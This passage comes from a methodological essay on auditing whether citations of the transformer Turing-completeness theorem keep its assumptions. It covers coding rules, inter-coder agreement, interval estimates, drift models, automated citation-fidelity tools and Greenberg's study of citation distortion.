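- *Contradicted*: the text denies the assumption, as in the invented sentence "Pérez and colleagues proved this even for fixed precision".
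- *Not needed*: the text doesn't mention the assumption, but the cited paper supports this particular claim without it.
- *Absent*: the text doesn't mention the assumption, and the claim needs it.

Coders first check the citing sentence for words that state the assumption, which takes little mathematical knowledge. If they find none, they ask whether the claim needs the assumption, which takes more.

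"Not needed" applies when an author cites a different result from the same paper. For example, the proof that a transformer without position codes can't recognize whether a string has an even number of a's places few restrictions on how attention turns scores into weights, so an author who cites it doesn't need to mention hard attention. Suppose 60 of 200 reporting citations state an assumption and another 20 don't need it (invented numbers). An audit should publish both the retention rate as defined earlier, which is 30%, and the rate among citations that need the assumption or state it anyway, which is 60 out of 180, or 33%.

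A phrase like "under certain conditions" indicates that a theorem has assumptions without identifying any of them, so coders mark them all as vaguely signalled. Vaguely signalled assumptions shouldn't count as retained, because readers know to be careful but still can't tell whether the theorem applies to a given model.

#### The strength of the relation

An author can also overstate how two systems are related while keeping every assumption, or can omit the assumptions but choose a cautious verb. Coders should record the verb separately, on a scale such as:

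1. resemblance ("can be viewed as", "is analogous to");
2. possibility ("can simulate", "can implement");
3. equivalence ("is equivalent to");
4. identity ("is").

The wording in *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) spans much of this scale within a few pages. It says that one recurrent model's update is "mathematically equivalent" to a step of gradient descent, that other papers prove looped models "implicitly implement multi-step gradient descent", and that both kinds of method perform refinement "analogous to optimization algorithms". These phrases refer to different results, so the variation isn't a fault in itself, but coders have to compare each verb with what the cited theorem proves. They should code "Turing complete" as a statement of possibility even when the verb is "is", because it means that the class of transformers contains one for each Turing machine, not that every transformer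 has the property.

#### What the source itself makes visible

For each assumption, the auditor also records the most prominent place where the cited paper states it. The title and abstract of the 2019 paper by Pérez and colleagues mention none of the four. The statement of the theorem includes position codes, and the introduction says that the proof assumes arbitrary precision and uses hard attention. Unlimited intermediate steps are the hardest to find because they are part of the definition of accepting a string, under which the transformer accepts if it produces an accepting output after *some* number of outputs. A citing author could read the abstract and the theorem carefully and still not know that the result depends on this assumption.

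Hard attention is mentioned in the abstract of the 2021 version, so an author who cites that version without mentioning it has dropped an assumption that was easy to find. Leaving out precision, however, repeats an omission in the source. The audit should therefore record which version each paper cites and report the two kinds of omission separately.

### Five citations of one theorem

The table applies the codes to five texts that report the theorem, using the fixed passage and any convention that covers the whole paper.

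| Citing text | Precision | Hard attention | Intermediate steps | Position codes | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Big Bird* | Stated | Absent | Vague | Absent | "is Turing Complete" |
| *On the Computational Power of Transformers and its Implications in Sequence Modeling* (2020) | Stated | Absent | Absent | Absent | "can simulate" |
| *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) | Vague | Vague | Vague | Vague | "are Turing complete" |
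| *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* | Stated | Absent | Stated | Absent | "is capable of" |
| *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | "is thus Turing complete" |

The easiest to code is *On the Computational Power of Transformers*, which says in a single sentence that a transformer can simulate a Turing machine "given arbitrary precision". It is also the only one of the five that states precision in the citing sentence. The fixed passage adds *Big Bird*, and counting conventions adds a third. The decision about how far to read can therefore triple the count, at least in a set of examples this small. (The five are hand-picked, so they can't show how common any of these codes is.)

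For *Big Bird*, "absent" seems a better code for hard attention than "contradicted", which should require a denial that the proof uses the particular assumption. *Big Bird* says that the theorem makes "one unrealistic assumption", namely precision. This could imply that hard attention is realistic, although Pérez and colleagues list it among the ways their model departs from usual practice, but it doesn't deny that the proof uses hard attention. Under the same rule, "realistic abstractions" in *Ask, and it shall be given* is a vague signal, though a misleading one. On intermediate steps, *Big Bird* explains that the proof uses tokens to represent the history of the tape. A reader could guess from this that the model writes out many tokens, but not that the number has to be unlimited.

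*Formal Aspects of Language Modeling*, a set of course notes, first says that a "fundamental result" shows that transformers are Turing complete. It then vaguely attributes conflicting results in the field to "different theoretical abstractions". Later it mentions infinite precision, but as a condition of the notes' own proof, which builds on the one by Pérez and colleagues. This mention doesn't count as retaining the assumption, because the condition must be attached to the cited theorem. Some coders will reasonably find that rule too strict, since anyone who reads the whole section learns about precision. Recording assumptions that appear elsewhere in the paper at least preserves that information.

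*Agentic Large Language Models* defines a Turing complete system as one that can run any algorithm but may "take infinite time and memory". This phrase is three sentences before the citing sentence, just outside the fixed passage. Even inside the passage, it wouldn't count as a retained assumption, because it describes Turing complete systems in general and not what the cited proof assumes about transformers.

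The hardest case to code is *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, which adds a limit instead of dropping one. It cites Pérez and colleagues and three other papers for the claim that a transformer with intermediate steps can reproduce a Turing machine on inputs of "bounded length". The original theorem has no such bound. The sentence is true, because a result for all inputs covers those of bounded length, but it makes the theorem look weaker than it is.

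The added limit also makes arbitrary precision unnecessary. There are only finitely many inputs up to a given length, so among those on which the machine halts, one takes the longest, and a fixed number of bits is enough to number the steps of every halting run. The paper's convention already settles the code for precision, but without the convention the code would have been "not needed" instead of "absent".

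Cui and colleagues would probably prefer this wording to the original and see "bounded length" as a correction. They argue that a proof in which the precision and the context window grow with the input describes a family of transformers, one for each input length, not a single transformer. The protocol can't settle this dispute, but it can include a separate mark for *limit added* so that such sentences aren't just recorded under the other codes.

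### Which omissions are harmless

Omitting an assumption is harmful if it makes the citing sentence false, and harmless if it only makes the sentence less specific. After marking an assumption as absent, the coder can tell which by looking for a system that the sentence covers but the theorem doesn't, and checking whether the claim fails for that system.

"Transformers are Turing complete" is false for a transformer that has logarithmic precision and answers without intermediate steps, because such a transformer is limited to TC⁰.

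The rule needs a third answer for cases like hard attention. In November 2025, Jiang and colleagues described the Turing completeness of transformers with softmax attention and intermediate steps as an open problem, then proved it. An author who left out hard attention in 2020 had therefore claimed more than anyone had proved, but the claim turned out to be true. Coders should mark that sentence *unsettled* at the date of publication, because "false" would be too harsh and "harmless" too generous. From late 2025, the same omission makes a sentence less specific but not false, though the citation is still a misattribution.

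The newer theorem also has its own conditions. The basic model studied by Jiang and colleagues is Turing complete only for inputs written with a single symbol and, more generally, for a restricted set of languages. To cover all languages, they had to add relative position codes, which depend on how far apart two tokens are. An author who relies on this theorem to drop hard attention therefore has to keep position codes.

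A sentence like "transformers are Turing complete" can mean that some transformers, under some idealization, can imitate any Turing machine, or that the transformers people use can do so. Without its assumptions stated, the sentence is true on the first reading but at best unproved on the second. Coders should choose the reading that the citing paper relies on for its next step.

In a list of theoretical results, the first reading will usually be right, but *Agentic Large Language Models* needs the second. It presents the theorem as a surprising answer just after saying that language models have difficulty keeping track of state and that this suggests transformers may not be Turing complete. To see the theorem as an answer to the difficulties of actual models, a reader has to assume that it applies to them.

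Cui and colleagues show that a model's computational power can depend on how it handles text that no longer fits in its context window, even when the window size and precision are fixed. If earlier text is replaced with a summary of limited length, as several coding assistants do, the whole system needs only constant memory. It can then recognize only what a finite automaton can, so it can't check whether two strings of arbitrary length are identical. If the model instead reads from the front of a queue, drops the oldest token and adds each new one at the back, it is as powerful as a Turing machine whose memory grows in proportion to the input. A model that can read and write an external memory can be Turing complete.

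People call physical computers Turing complete without misleading anyone, even though no computer has unlimited memory. Comparing the network to a computer is reasonable but incomplete, because a computer that runs out of memory can use another disk with the same processor. In the proof by Pérez and colleagues, a longer computation requires more digits in the numbers inside the network and a longer text for it to attend to. The missing assumption therefore concerns the part of the system that engineers hold fixed.

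The audit should have two passes, instead of a single grade like that of Cobb and colleagues, because judging harm takes more knowledge of the theory than assigning the five codes. In the first pass, coders assign the codes without seeing each passage's date or authors, so that an expectation of drift can't influence them. In the second, two specialists judge harm, seeing the date and using the assumption list as it stood on that date.

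### Agreement between coders

Coders need practice before the real coding starts. Lauscher and colleagues gave each of their nine annotators an hour of individual training, checked an hour of independent work, and then used a second hour of training to correct mistakes. Annotators could mark a case as "Unsure", and two of them later tried to resolve those cases. Jantsch and colleagues revised their guidelines over five rounds. In each round, several people annotated five to ten passages separately and then compared their answers. An audit of a theorem could follow the same steps, as long as the practice passages don't enter the final sample.

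Two coders then code every passage independently. If most citations omit an assumption, they will often agree by chance, and kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of passages on which they agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if each coder assigned codes at random but at their own usual rates. Here is an invented result for one assumption in 100 passages, with "stated" counted as retained and every other code, for simplicity, counted as absent:

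| | Coder B: retained | Coder B: absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: retained | 30 | 12 | 42 |
| Coder A: absent | 8 | 50 | 58 |
| Total | 38 | 62 | 100 |

The coders agree on 80 of the 100 passages, so $p_o=0.80$. By chance, they would both choose "retained" for 0.42 × 0.38 of the passages and both choose "absent" for 0.58 × 0.62, so $p_e\approx0.52$. Kappa is then 0.28/0.48, or about 0.58, which is close to the 0.55 that Jantsch and colleagues reported for their labels and lower than the 0.69 for the MAHA report. This kappa would be disappointing for a question as simple as whether the text names an assumption, and the auditor should check the 20 disagreements for a missing rule.

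The two coders nevertheless produce similar retention rates, 42% and 38%, because most of their disagreements cancel out. An audit with mediocre agreement can therefore give a usable overall rate, but it will be less reliable for comparing groups or years, because random coding errors make real differences look smaller.

Kappa can also be low when the coding is good. In another invented example, two coders agree on "retained" for 2 passages and on "absent" for 90, and disagree on 8, four in each direction. They agree on 92% of passages, but kappa is only 0.29, because two people who almost always answered "absent" would agree nearly as often by chance. This is likely with assumptions that hardly anyone states. The auditor should publish the full table for each assumption and the kappa calculated before the coders discuss their answers. The auditor could later use the same tables to test a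 language model fairly as a coder.

### Rates and their uncertainty

Suppose 60 of 200 reporting citations state an assumption (invented numbers again). The retention rate is 30%, but another sample would give a slightly different figure. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for the true rate. With $\hat p$ as the observed rate, *n* as the number of citations and *z* = 1.96 for a 95% interval, it is

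$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}},$$

which comes to about 24% to 37%. The simpler textbook interval is almost the same here, but it fails for rare qualifiers. If none of 50 citations mentioned hard attention, the textbook formula would give a range from 0% to 0%, as if the auditor had proved that nobody ever mentions it. The Wilson interval is 0% to 7%.

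Both intervals assume that every citation is an independent piece of evidence. Two citations in the same paper aren't, since an author who mentions precision in the introduction will probably remember it in the discussion. If papers contain *m* reporting citations each and the correlation between citations in the same paper is $\rho$, the sample is worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

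independent citations. With 200 citations from 100 papers and a correlation of 0.5 (invented), that is about 133, and the interval widens to roughly 23% to 38%. The easiest remedy is to pick one reporting citation at random from each paper. Papers by the same authors can have the same problem, because authors reuse their own sentences. If the sample also has weights, the auditor can resample whole papers within each group many times, recalculate the weighted rate each time, and use the spread of the results as the interval.

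### Testing for drift

Detecting a change in retention takes many more citations than estimating a single rate. Suppose measured retention falls from 40% in one period to 30% in the next, with 100 citations from each. The 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of 23 percentage points to a rise of 3, so there may have been no real change. An 80% chance of detecting a 10-point fall would require about 350 citations from each period, which less famous theorems may not have.

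A regression uses the sample more efficiently than a comparison of two periods, because it takes account of the exact year. For citation *j* in paper *i*, let $p_{ij}$ be the probability that it states the assumption. Then

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}}=\beta_0+\beta_1\,\text{year}_i+\beta_2\,\text{survey}_i+\beta_3\,(\text{year}_i\times\text{survey}_i)+u_i.$$

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds, which keeps the predicted probabilities between 0 and 1. The variable "survey" is 1 for surveys and 0 for research papers, so $\beta_1$ is the yearly trend for research papers and $\beta_3$ is how much that trend differs for surveys. The term $u_i$ is a random amount for each paper, shared by all its citations, which accounts for clustering. (If nearly every paper has only one reporting citation, the data can't support this term and the auditor should leave it out.)

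A negative $\beta_1$ means drift. If $\beta_1$ were −0.15, the odds of stating the assumption would fall by about 14% a year. If a typical research paper from 2020 had a 50% chance of stating it, one from 2025 would have a 32% chance. The auditor should fit the model separately for each assumption, because retention may fall for one and rise for another.

The model can detect drift over time, but not whether authors lost a qualifier by copying from one another. To look for copying, coders would have to record whether the passage also cites a survey or a later paper for the same claim. This is an imperfect clue, since an author can copy a sentence from a survey and cite only the original paper.

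As with the opioid letter, critics could raise the overall rate, so the model should include a term for whether the citation supports or criticizes the use of the theorem. New theorems cause a similar problem, because some authors may have left out the precision assumption on purpose after the fixed-precision result of June 2025.

The two versions of the paper by Pérez and colleagues allow a more specific test, because only the later abstract names hard attention and neither names precision. Suppose, with invented figures, that among papers published before mid-2025, those citing the 2021 version retain hard attention 25 percentage points more often than those citing the earlier version, and retain precision 5 points more often. The 5 points would reflect general differences between the two groups, and the remaining 20 could be due to the abstract. This result would be suggestive at best,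 because many authors copy a reference without opening that version of the paper.

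## Automated measures of citation fidelity

Two people coding a few hundred passages can estimate a retention rate, but that sample will often be too small to detect drift. A program can score millions of citations. *The Noisy Path from Source to Citation*, by Hong Chen, Misha Teplitskiy and David Jurgens, is the largest such study. It covers about 13 million sentence pairs from many fields, each with a citing sentence and a sentence from the cited paper. The study wasn't designed for theorems, so whether its results apply to them depends on how the scoring works.

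### How the program scores a citation

Chen and colleagues started with about 42 million English-language papers whose full text was available. Their program then works in four steps:

1. It keeps a citing sentence only if the sentence ends with a bracketed reference to a single work.
2. A classifier (a model that sorts text into categories) keeps "background" citations and removes those with another purpose, such as borrowing a method. Its F1 was 0.81. F1 combines the share of a model's picks that are right with the share of right answers it finds, and 1 is perfect.
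3. Another classifier sorts the sentences of the cited paper into background, objective, methods, results and conclusions. The program keeps only results and conclusions, about 30% of the sentences. This classifier learned from 200,000 abstracts in PubMed, a database of medical research, and reached an F1 of 0.92 on abstracts it had not seen.
4. A scoring model compares the citing sentence with every sentence that remains, from 1 (completely different information) to 5 (completely the same). The highest score becomes the citation's fidelity.

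Because authors cite whole papers without saying which sentence they mean, Chen and colleagues take the highest score among the cited paper's sentences, which they call an upper bound. This probably favours citations of long papers, since more sentences give more chances of a good match by luck, and their analysis doesn't adjust for the cited paper's length.

Most scores are close to 3.5. In an example that Chen and colleagues give of high fidelity, the citing sentence reports that music and talking to a baby before birth "might prevent" traits of autism. The matched sentence only says that they are "associated with" a reduction in autistic-like behaviours. The pair scored 4.147, although an association doesn't establish prevention. (The title of the cited paper does say that such training "may reduce" these behaviours, so the citing author may have taken the stronger claim from there.)

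### What goes with a higher score

Chen and colleagues used a regression to see which features of a citation go with a higher score. Citations scored 0.029 higher when both papers were in the same field, 0.024 higher when the cited paper was free to read, and 0.017 higher when the papers shared an author. Scores were 0.007 lower for each year between the two papers. Compared with a mixed category of other publications, review articles scored 0.080 higher, journal articles 0.058 higher, and conference papers 0.032 higher. Scores were highest for medium-sized teams and fell slightly as the first author became more senior, but the last author's seniority made no clear difference.

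Highly cited papers had lower scores, which could matter for famous theorems, but the effect is small. In the regression, an extra 10,000 citations is associated with a drop of about 0.04. All the factors together explain only about 5% of the variation in scores.

Chen and colleagues treat the result for shared authors as a check on their measure, since people should know their own work best. But people also reuse their own phrases, which would raise the score whether or not they kept the qualifiers.

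The differences between fields are much larger. Biology scored 0.245 higher than physics, medicine 0.231 higher, and computer science only 0.039 higher. Chen and colleagues suggest that life scientists engage more closely with the work they cite. Another possible explanation is that the classifier learned from medical abstracts. If it fails to recognize the main result of a physics or computer science paper, the citing sentence is compared with the wrong sentences. The low score for computer science is therefore weak evidence that computer scientists cite carelessly.

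### The telephone effect

Chen and colleagues also tested whether distortions pass from one paper to the next. They assembled about 50,000 pairs of papers that cite the same claim from the same original work, matched exactly on publication year and field. One paper in each pair also cites an intermediary, a third paper that cites the original. The papers that cited an intermediary scored 0.06 lower on average.

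That is 1.5% of the distance between 1 and 5. It is larger relative to the spread of the scores, which have a standard deviation of about 0.26 after the regression accounts for the other factors. If the scores are roughly normal with that spread, a randomly chosen citation without an intermediary would outscore a randomly chosen one with an intermediary about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. A shift of that size could matter across a whole literature, but it is no use for judging a single citation.

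The design is only quasi-experimental because authors chose whether to cite an intermediary. Papers that cite one may differ from the others in ways that matching on year and field doesn't remove. For instance, they may summarise a whole line of research and so describe each work in more general terms. Sentence length could also explain the effect. In the regression, 20 extra units of length go with a score 0.06 higher, which is as large as the whole effect. (Chen and colleagues define the unit as characters in one place and discuss it in words elsewhere.) The design could also underestimate the effect, because someone who copied a description from an intermediary without citing it would be in the comparison group.

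The later paper's score also tends to be lower when the intermediary's score is lower. MIDAS's *Citation Fidelity*, a University of Michigan summary of a talk by Chen, says that faithful intermediaries add no distortion and unfaithful ones compound it. If so, unfaithful intermediaries must have a larger effect than the average of 0.06.

This correlation could also arise without copying. Some findings may be hard for the model to match, for example because the original paper states them mainly in equations, and every citation of them would then get a low score. One could check whether the intermediary's score also predicts the score of the matched paper that never cited the intermediary. If it predicts both papers' scores equally well, copying isn't needed to explain the correlation.

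### Why the score may miss a lost assumption

Wright, Pei and colleagues (2022) developed the scoring model in *Modeling Information Change in Science Communication with Semantically Matched Paraphrases*. They had people with degrees in relevant fields rate 3,600 pairs of sentences, each with a finding from a paper and a sentence from a news story or a tweet. They added 2,400 easier pairs, which they labelled automatically. No pair took both its sentences from research papers. Agreement between raters was 0.52 to 0.57 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, so the model was trained on fairly noisy ratings.

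The raters judged whether two sentences discuss the same finding, not whether one follows from the other. In one example, a paper reports that "most of" a group of men began their antisocial behaviour in early childhood, while the news story attributes a history of such behaviour to the whole group. The raters gave the pair 4.4 out of 5. This is reasonable as a rating of shared information, but a model trained on such ratings will probably also treat the omission of "linear" from a cited theorem as a minor difference.

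Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their score combines topic, generality and accuracy, and that it doesn't correspond directly to miscitation. *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings* (2024) instead has annotators separately judge causality, certainty, generality and sensationalism in 800 pairs of findings and reports. The generality judgement comes closest to measuring qualifier loss, but it would not identify which assumption is missing.

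Theorems cause a further problem because their assumptions and conclusions are often in different sentences. Pérez and colleagues mention arbitrary precision when they describe their proof, and unlimited intermediate steps are part of a definition. A classifier trained on medical abstracts would probably label those sentences as background or methods and discard them. The best remaining match might then be a sentence saying only that transformers are Turing complete. Consider two invented citations:

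- "Transformers are Turing complete."
- "Transformers are Turing complete if their numbers have arbitrary precision."

The citation that omits the assumption matches that sentence almost word for word, while the one that includes it contains information the sentence lacks. The score could therefore rise when an author drops an assumption. This prediction is based on how the program works and would be easy to test.

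The program also excludes many citations that an audit of a theorem would need. It skips sentences that begin "Pérez and colleagues proved" and end without a bracketed reference, as well as sentences that cite several theorems together. Because it processes one sentence at a time, it would miss *Big Bird*'s remark about precision, which comes in the sentence after the citation.

### What newer tools measure

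For *ClaimFlow*, Pramanick, Hou and colleagues (2026) had two researchers mark 1,084 claims in 304 papers on language technology and classify 832 relations between a claim in a later paper and a claim in an earlier one. A later claim can support, extend, qualify or refute the earlier one, or mention it only as background. "Qualify" means that the later paper limits the earlier claim without rejecting it, as Shen and colleagues do with the claim that language models learn by gradient descent. The label does not measure qualifier loss, in which an author silently drops a limit from the earlier claim. Such a case would probably be labelled "support", "extend" or "background".

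The best model that Pramanick and colleagues tested, GPT-4o with four worked examples in its prompt, had an average F1 of 0.78 across the five labels and 0.75 for "qualify". The 0.75 is very uncertain because the test set probably contained only about seven qualifications (it held 15% of the papers, and 5.9% of the relations were qualifications). About 30% of the errors were confusions between extending a claim and qualifying it. In an audit of a theorem, the tool could still help to separate critics from supporters, who may retain the theorem's assumptions at different rates.

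*RIGOURATE* (James, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) checks a paper's claims against the paper's own evidence. Its dataset contains 10,641 claims from the abstracts and introductions of 872 machine learning papers. Language models selected evidence from the rest of each paper and rated how far each claim went beyond it, from 0 (well stated) to 1 (clearly overstated). Some ratings also drew on reviewers' comments. Two people with doctoral-level expertise rated 30 of the claims, and their agreement with the automatic scores was 0.62 (Krippendorff's alpha).

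James and colleagues then trained a smaller model to predict the ratings. It reached a concordance of 0.578, where 1 would mean identical scores. This measures agreement with other language models, and only the check on 30 claims compares the scores with human judgement. The tool leaves out sentences about earlier work, so it can't assess citations, but it might help identify theorems whose own abstracts omit an assumption.

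Tools for detecting quotation errors come closest to what an audit needs. In *Assessing citation integrity in biomedical publications* (Sarol, Ming and colleagues, 2024), life sciences students checked 3,063 citations of 100 highly cited biomedical papers and judged 39% to contain some error. They labelled only 111 citations (3.6%) as oversimplifying or overgeneralizing findings, compared with 417 as unclear about what the paper was cited for. The annotators agreed poorly on the accuracy labels, with a kappa of 0.31 even after practice.

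The models couldn't reliably tell the types of error apart, so Sarol and colleagues merged them into a few broad classes. Their best model, which they trained for the task, had an F1 of 0.43 for citations that were relevant but inaccurate. GPT-4 scored only 0.09 because it identified very few of these citations. Part of the difficulty was finding the right passage in the cited paper, since the search's top 20 sentences included only about half of those that people had chosen. With the sentences people had chosen, the trained model's F1 rose to 0.52. An assumption list would make this search unnecessary because it already contains what the model has to find.

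Sarol, Schneider and Kilicoglu, in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Detecting Citation Quotation Errors in Biomedical Literature*, later tested other models on the same collection. The best, Gemini 1.5 Pro, classified about 69% of the citations correctly. With the full cited article in its prompt, it caught 55 of 220 errors. It caught 113 when a search first selected five relevant sentences, but its overall accuracy was still 69%, so it must also have wrongly flagged more of the accurate citations. That accuracy is not much better than the roughly 61% that a program would have scored by calling every citation accurate, if errors were as common in the test set as in the whole collection.

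These tests date from early 2024 to January 2025, and current models would probably do better. But better models won't fix the low agreement between annotators, which limits the accuracy any model can show against their labels.

| Tool | What it compares | Performance | Likely result when a citation drops an assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Citing sentence with the closest finding in the cited paper | Scoring model learned from ratings with agreement of 0.52 to 0.57 | A slightly lower score, no change, or a higher one |
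| Pramanick and colleagues | Later claim with earlier claim | F1 of 0.75 for "qualify" | "Support", "extend" or "background" |
| James and colleagues | A paper's claim with its own evidence | Agreement with people of 0.62, on 30 claims | None, since it doesn't examine citations |
| Sarol and colleagues, trained model | Citation with passages from the cited paper | F1 of 0.43 for inaccurate citations | "Not accurate", along with other errors |
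| Sarol and colleagues, Gemini 1.5 Pro | Same | Catches 51% of errors | Flagged as an error, if caught |

### Testing a language model as a coder

None of these tools codes each assumption separately, but an auditor could give a language model the same passages, codes and assumption list that human coders use. The auditor would then have to measure how often the model is wrong.

Measuring the model's accuracy requires a test set of passages that two people have coded independently and then discussed. The passages should be a random sample of the citations in the audit. The auditor should use other passages to write and revise the model's instructions, because adjusting them to fit the test set would overstate the model's accuracy.

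Error rates have to be measured separately for each assumption, because a model may easily detect "arbitrary precision" but miss the many ways of describing hard attention. The two rates that matter are the catch rate, the share of passages stating the assumption that the model marks as stating it, and the false-alarm rate, the share of other passages that it marks by mistake. Rare assumptions need a large test set. If only 20 passages mention hard attention and the model finds 18, its catch rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 70% to 97%.

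False alarms are a particular risk with famous theorems. A language model's training data probably includes the theorem, so the model may report that a passage states an assumption the theorem needs when the passage doesn't. The auditor can reduce this risk by having the model quote the words that state the assumption and then checking with a text search that they appear in the passage.

Pairs of sentences that differ only in a qualifier provide a sharper test. Here are three invented versions of one citation:

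- "Transformers with arbitrary precision are Turing complete (Pérez et al.)."
- "Transformers are Turing complete (Pérez et al.)."
- "Transformers are Turing complete (Pérez et al.), and so are recurrent networks with arbitrary precision (Siegelmann and Sontag)."

Only the version that begins "Transformers with arbitrary precision" should count as stating precision for the transformer theorem. The codes for the other assumptions should be the same in all three versions. James and colleagues similarly rewrote one claim several ways while keeping the evidence fixed. A version that began "We formally prove" scored 0.85 for overstatement, and one that began "Our observations suggest" scored 0.1. But their versions differed in several words, so the scores don't show which words made the difference.

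The same pairs could test the fidelity score used by Chen and colleagues. If removing "linear" or "with arbitrary precision" hardly lowers the score, the score can't be used to measure qualifier loss. Invented sentences are tidier than real ones, though, so a model that passes this test still has to be checked on the hand-coded test set.

### Correcting the rate for coding errors

Once the auditor knows the error rates, correcting the model's count is simple. Let *R* be the true retention rate, *s* the catch rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. The share of citations that the model marks as stating the assumption is then

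$$q=sR+f(1-R),\qquad\text{so}\qquad R=\frac{q-f}{s-f}.$$

In an invented example, the model codes 2,000 reporting citations and marks 35% as stating arbitrary precision. In a random test set of 300 passages, people find the assumption in 100. The model marks 85 of those and wrongly marks 20 of the other 200. Then *s* = 0.85, *f* = 0.10, and the corrected rate is (0.35 − 0.10)/(0.85 − 0.10), or about 33%.

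The correction is small here because misses and false alarms nearly cancel, but it can be large for a rare assumption. If the model had the same error rates for hard attention and marked 12% of citations, the corrected rate would be 0.02/0.75, or about 3%, and most of the marked citations would be false alarms.

A published result shows how much can depend on false alarms. Sarol and colleagues applied Gemini 1.5 Pro to 2,898 citations of much-cited medical papers. It flagged 34% as wrong, which they take as confirmation that such errors are common. They give the catch rate, 51%, but no false-alarm rate. If the false-alarm rate were 10%, the corrected share of wrong citations would be 58%, and if it were 30%, the share would be 18%. (Both calculations also assume that the model performs equally well on the new citations.)

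Coding more citations by machine doesn't remove the uncertainty in the error rates. In the invented example about precision, the 95% interval for the corrected rate is roughly 28% to 39%. The 300 hand-coded passages alone give the same interval, so with this correction the other citations don't make the estimate of the overall rate any more precise.

The model is more useful for measuring drift. Suppose the 2,000 citations are split evenly between an earlier and a later period, and the model marks 38% of the earlier ones and 32% of the later ones. If its error rates stay the same, false alarms cancel out in the comparison, and the corrected fall is 0.06/0.75, or 8 percentage points, with an interval of about 2 to 14. An estimate from only 150 hand-coded passages per period would have an interval running from a fall of 19 points to a rise of 3.

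But the error rates may change. If authors began to describe precision in ways the model didn't recognize, its catch rate might drop from 85% to 70%. With a constant true retention rate of 33%, the share it marked would fall from 35% to 30%, and an auditor using the old error rates would report a drift of about 7 points that never happened. The test set therefore needs enough passages from each period to estimate the error rates separately. To compare surveys with research papers, it likewise needs enough passages from each type.

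## Whether surveys pass on or drop the assumptions

An audit should compare surveys with research papers because an assumption missing from a survey can go missing again in every paper that relies on it. But surveys can also restore assumptions that are hard to find in the original papers, because an author who puts many theorems side by side has to explain why some of them seem to contradict each other. For example, "Transformers are Turing complete" and "transformers can't go beyond constant-depth circuits" make sense in one table only if it has columns for precision and intermediate steps. Those columns would show that the proof by Pérez and colleagues assumes unlimited intermediate steps.

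A survey does harm when it omits an assumption and people read it instead of the original paper. The survey may give a theorem only one sentence, and a reader who trusts that sentence has little reason to read the proof. That reader may then cite the survey, or cite the original without having read it.

### How reviews spread a claim about muscle disease

Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, traced one medical claim through the literature. The claim is that β amyloid, a protein known for its role in Alzheimer's disease, also builds up in and injures the muscle fibres of people with inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease.

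He searched PubMed for English-language papers that might connect muscle disease with β amyloid or two related molecules, and found 766. Of these, 242 discussed the molecules in this disease. He copied out every statement about the claim and recorded the papers it cited, for a total of 675 citations. He then sorted the papers into original data, reviews, animal or cell experiments, and others. He judged that 636 of the citations supported the claim, 18 were neutral and 21 were critical. A second investigator checked the extracted text and citations for 17% of the papers, including all those with original data.

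Only ten papers had data on whether patients' muscle contains these molecules. Four, all from one laboratory, supported the claim, and six weakened or contradicted it. Three of the six came from independent laboratories, which found no affected fibres in 28 of their 35 patients. Yet the four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to original data.

Reviews played a large part in spreading the claim. Greenberg counted 220,553 supporting citation paths, which are chains in which each paper cites the next. One review lay on 63% of these paths, and four reviews by the same research group lay on 95%. By comparison, one randomly chosen paper lay on 2%, and four lay on 8%. The four reviews had no data of their own, and no review article mentioned the data critical of the claim.

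Counting paths makes reviews look more important than counting citations would. Suppose 50 papers cite a review that cites four papers with data. Those 54 citations create 200 two-step paths through the review. So the 63% doesn't mean that 63% of authors learned the claim from one review.

Greenberg calls it "citation transmutation" when a hypothesis becomes a fact through citation alone. His example is a narrower claim, that β amyloid builds up *before* other damage appears. In 27 papers, authors stated this as a hypothesis, a likelihood or a fact, and backed it with 37 citations. One of the original papers had proposed only that the deposits "may represent early changes". A later paper cited it for the unqualified claim that the deposits come before the holes that form in diseased fibres. Nine of the 37 citations led to papers that didn't discuss the timing at all. Dropping "may" is similar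 to turning "some weights make a transformer perform gradient descent" into "transformers perform gradient descent".

The network shows which papers cited which. Greenberg also read the statements, so he could show that some claimed more than their sources did. He couldn't show that a review had convinced anyone of a claim, since an author might have been convinced by the original data and cited the review for convenience. He also measured each paper's "authority" with a method like the ones search engines use to rank web pages, and took this as a sign of what researchers believed. When he simulated adding citations of the comparable critical papers to every supportive statement, five of the six critical papers gained authority. This shows that selective citation affected the ranking, but not that researchers would have changed their minds if those papers had been cited.

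He also chose the claim because it mattered for patients, so his results can't show how often reviews have this effect.

The same kind of network for the theorem by Pérez and colleagues would probably show no problem, because most chains of citations would end at a real proof. To see which assumptions were dropped, an auditor would have to label each citation with the assumptions that the citing text states.

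### Surveys checked against the assumption list

*What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, 2023) aims to restore assumptions. A formal language is a set of strings defined by an exact rule, such as all strings with an even number of a's. The paper's abstract says it will document the "diverse assumptions" behind different results and reconcile findings that seem contradictory. Because the abstract doesn't name any of the assumptions, the codes used for citing sentences classify it as signaling them vaguely.

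People who try to list every assumption can still miss one. David Chiang, who co-wrote the survey, also co-wrote the lecture slides whose corrected statement of Turing completeness left out the assumption about precision.

A broader survey, Suh and Cheng (2024), in *A Survey on Statistical Theory of Deep Learning*, covers both the tangent kernel and in-context gradient descent, and treats their assumptions very differently. For the kernel, it starts from a network with one hidden layer of *M* neurons,

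$$f(x)=\frac{\alpha}{M}\sum_{r=1}^{M}a_r\,\sigma(w_r^\top x),$$

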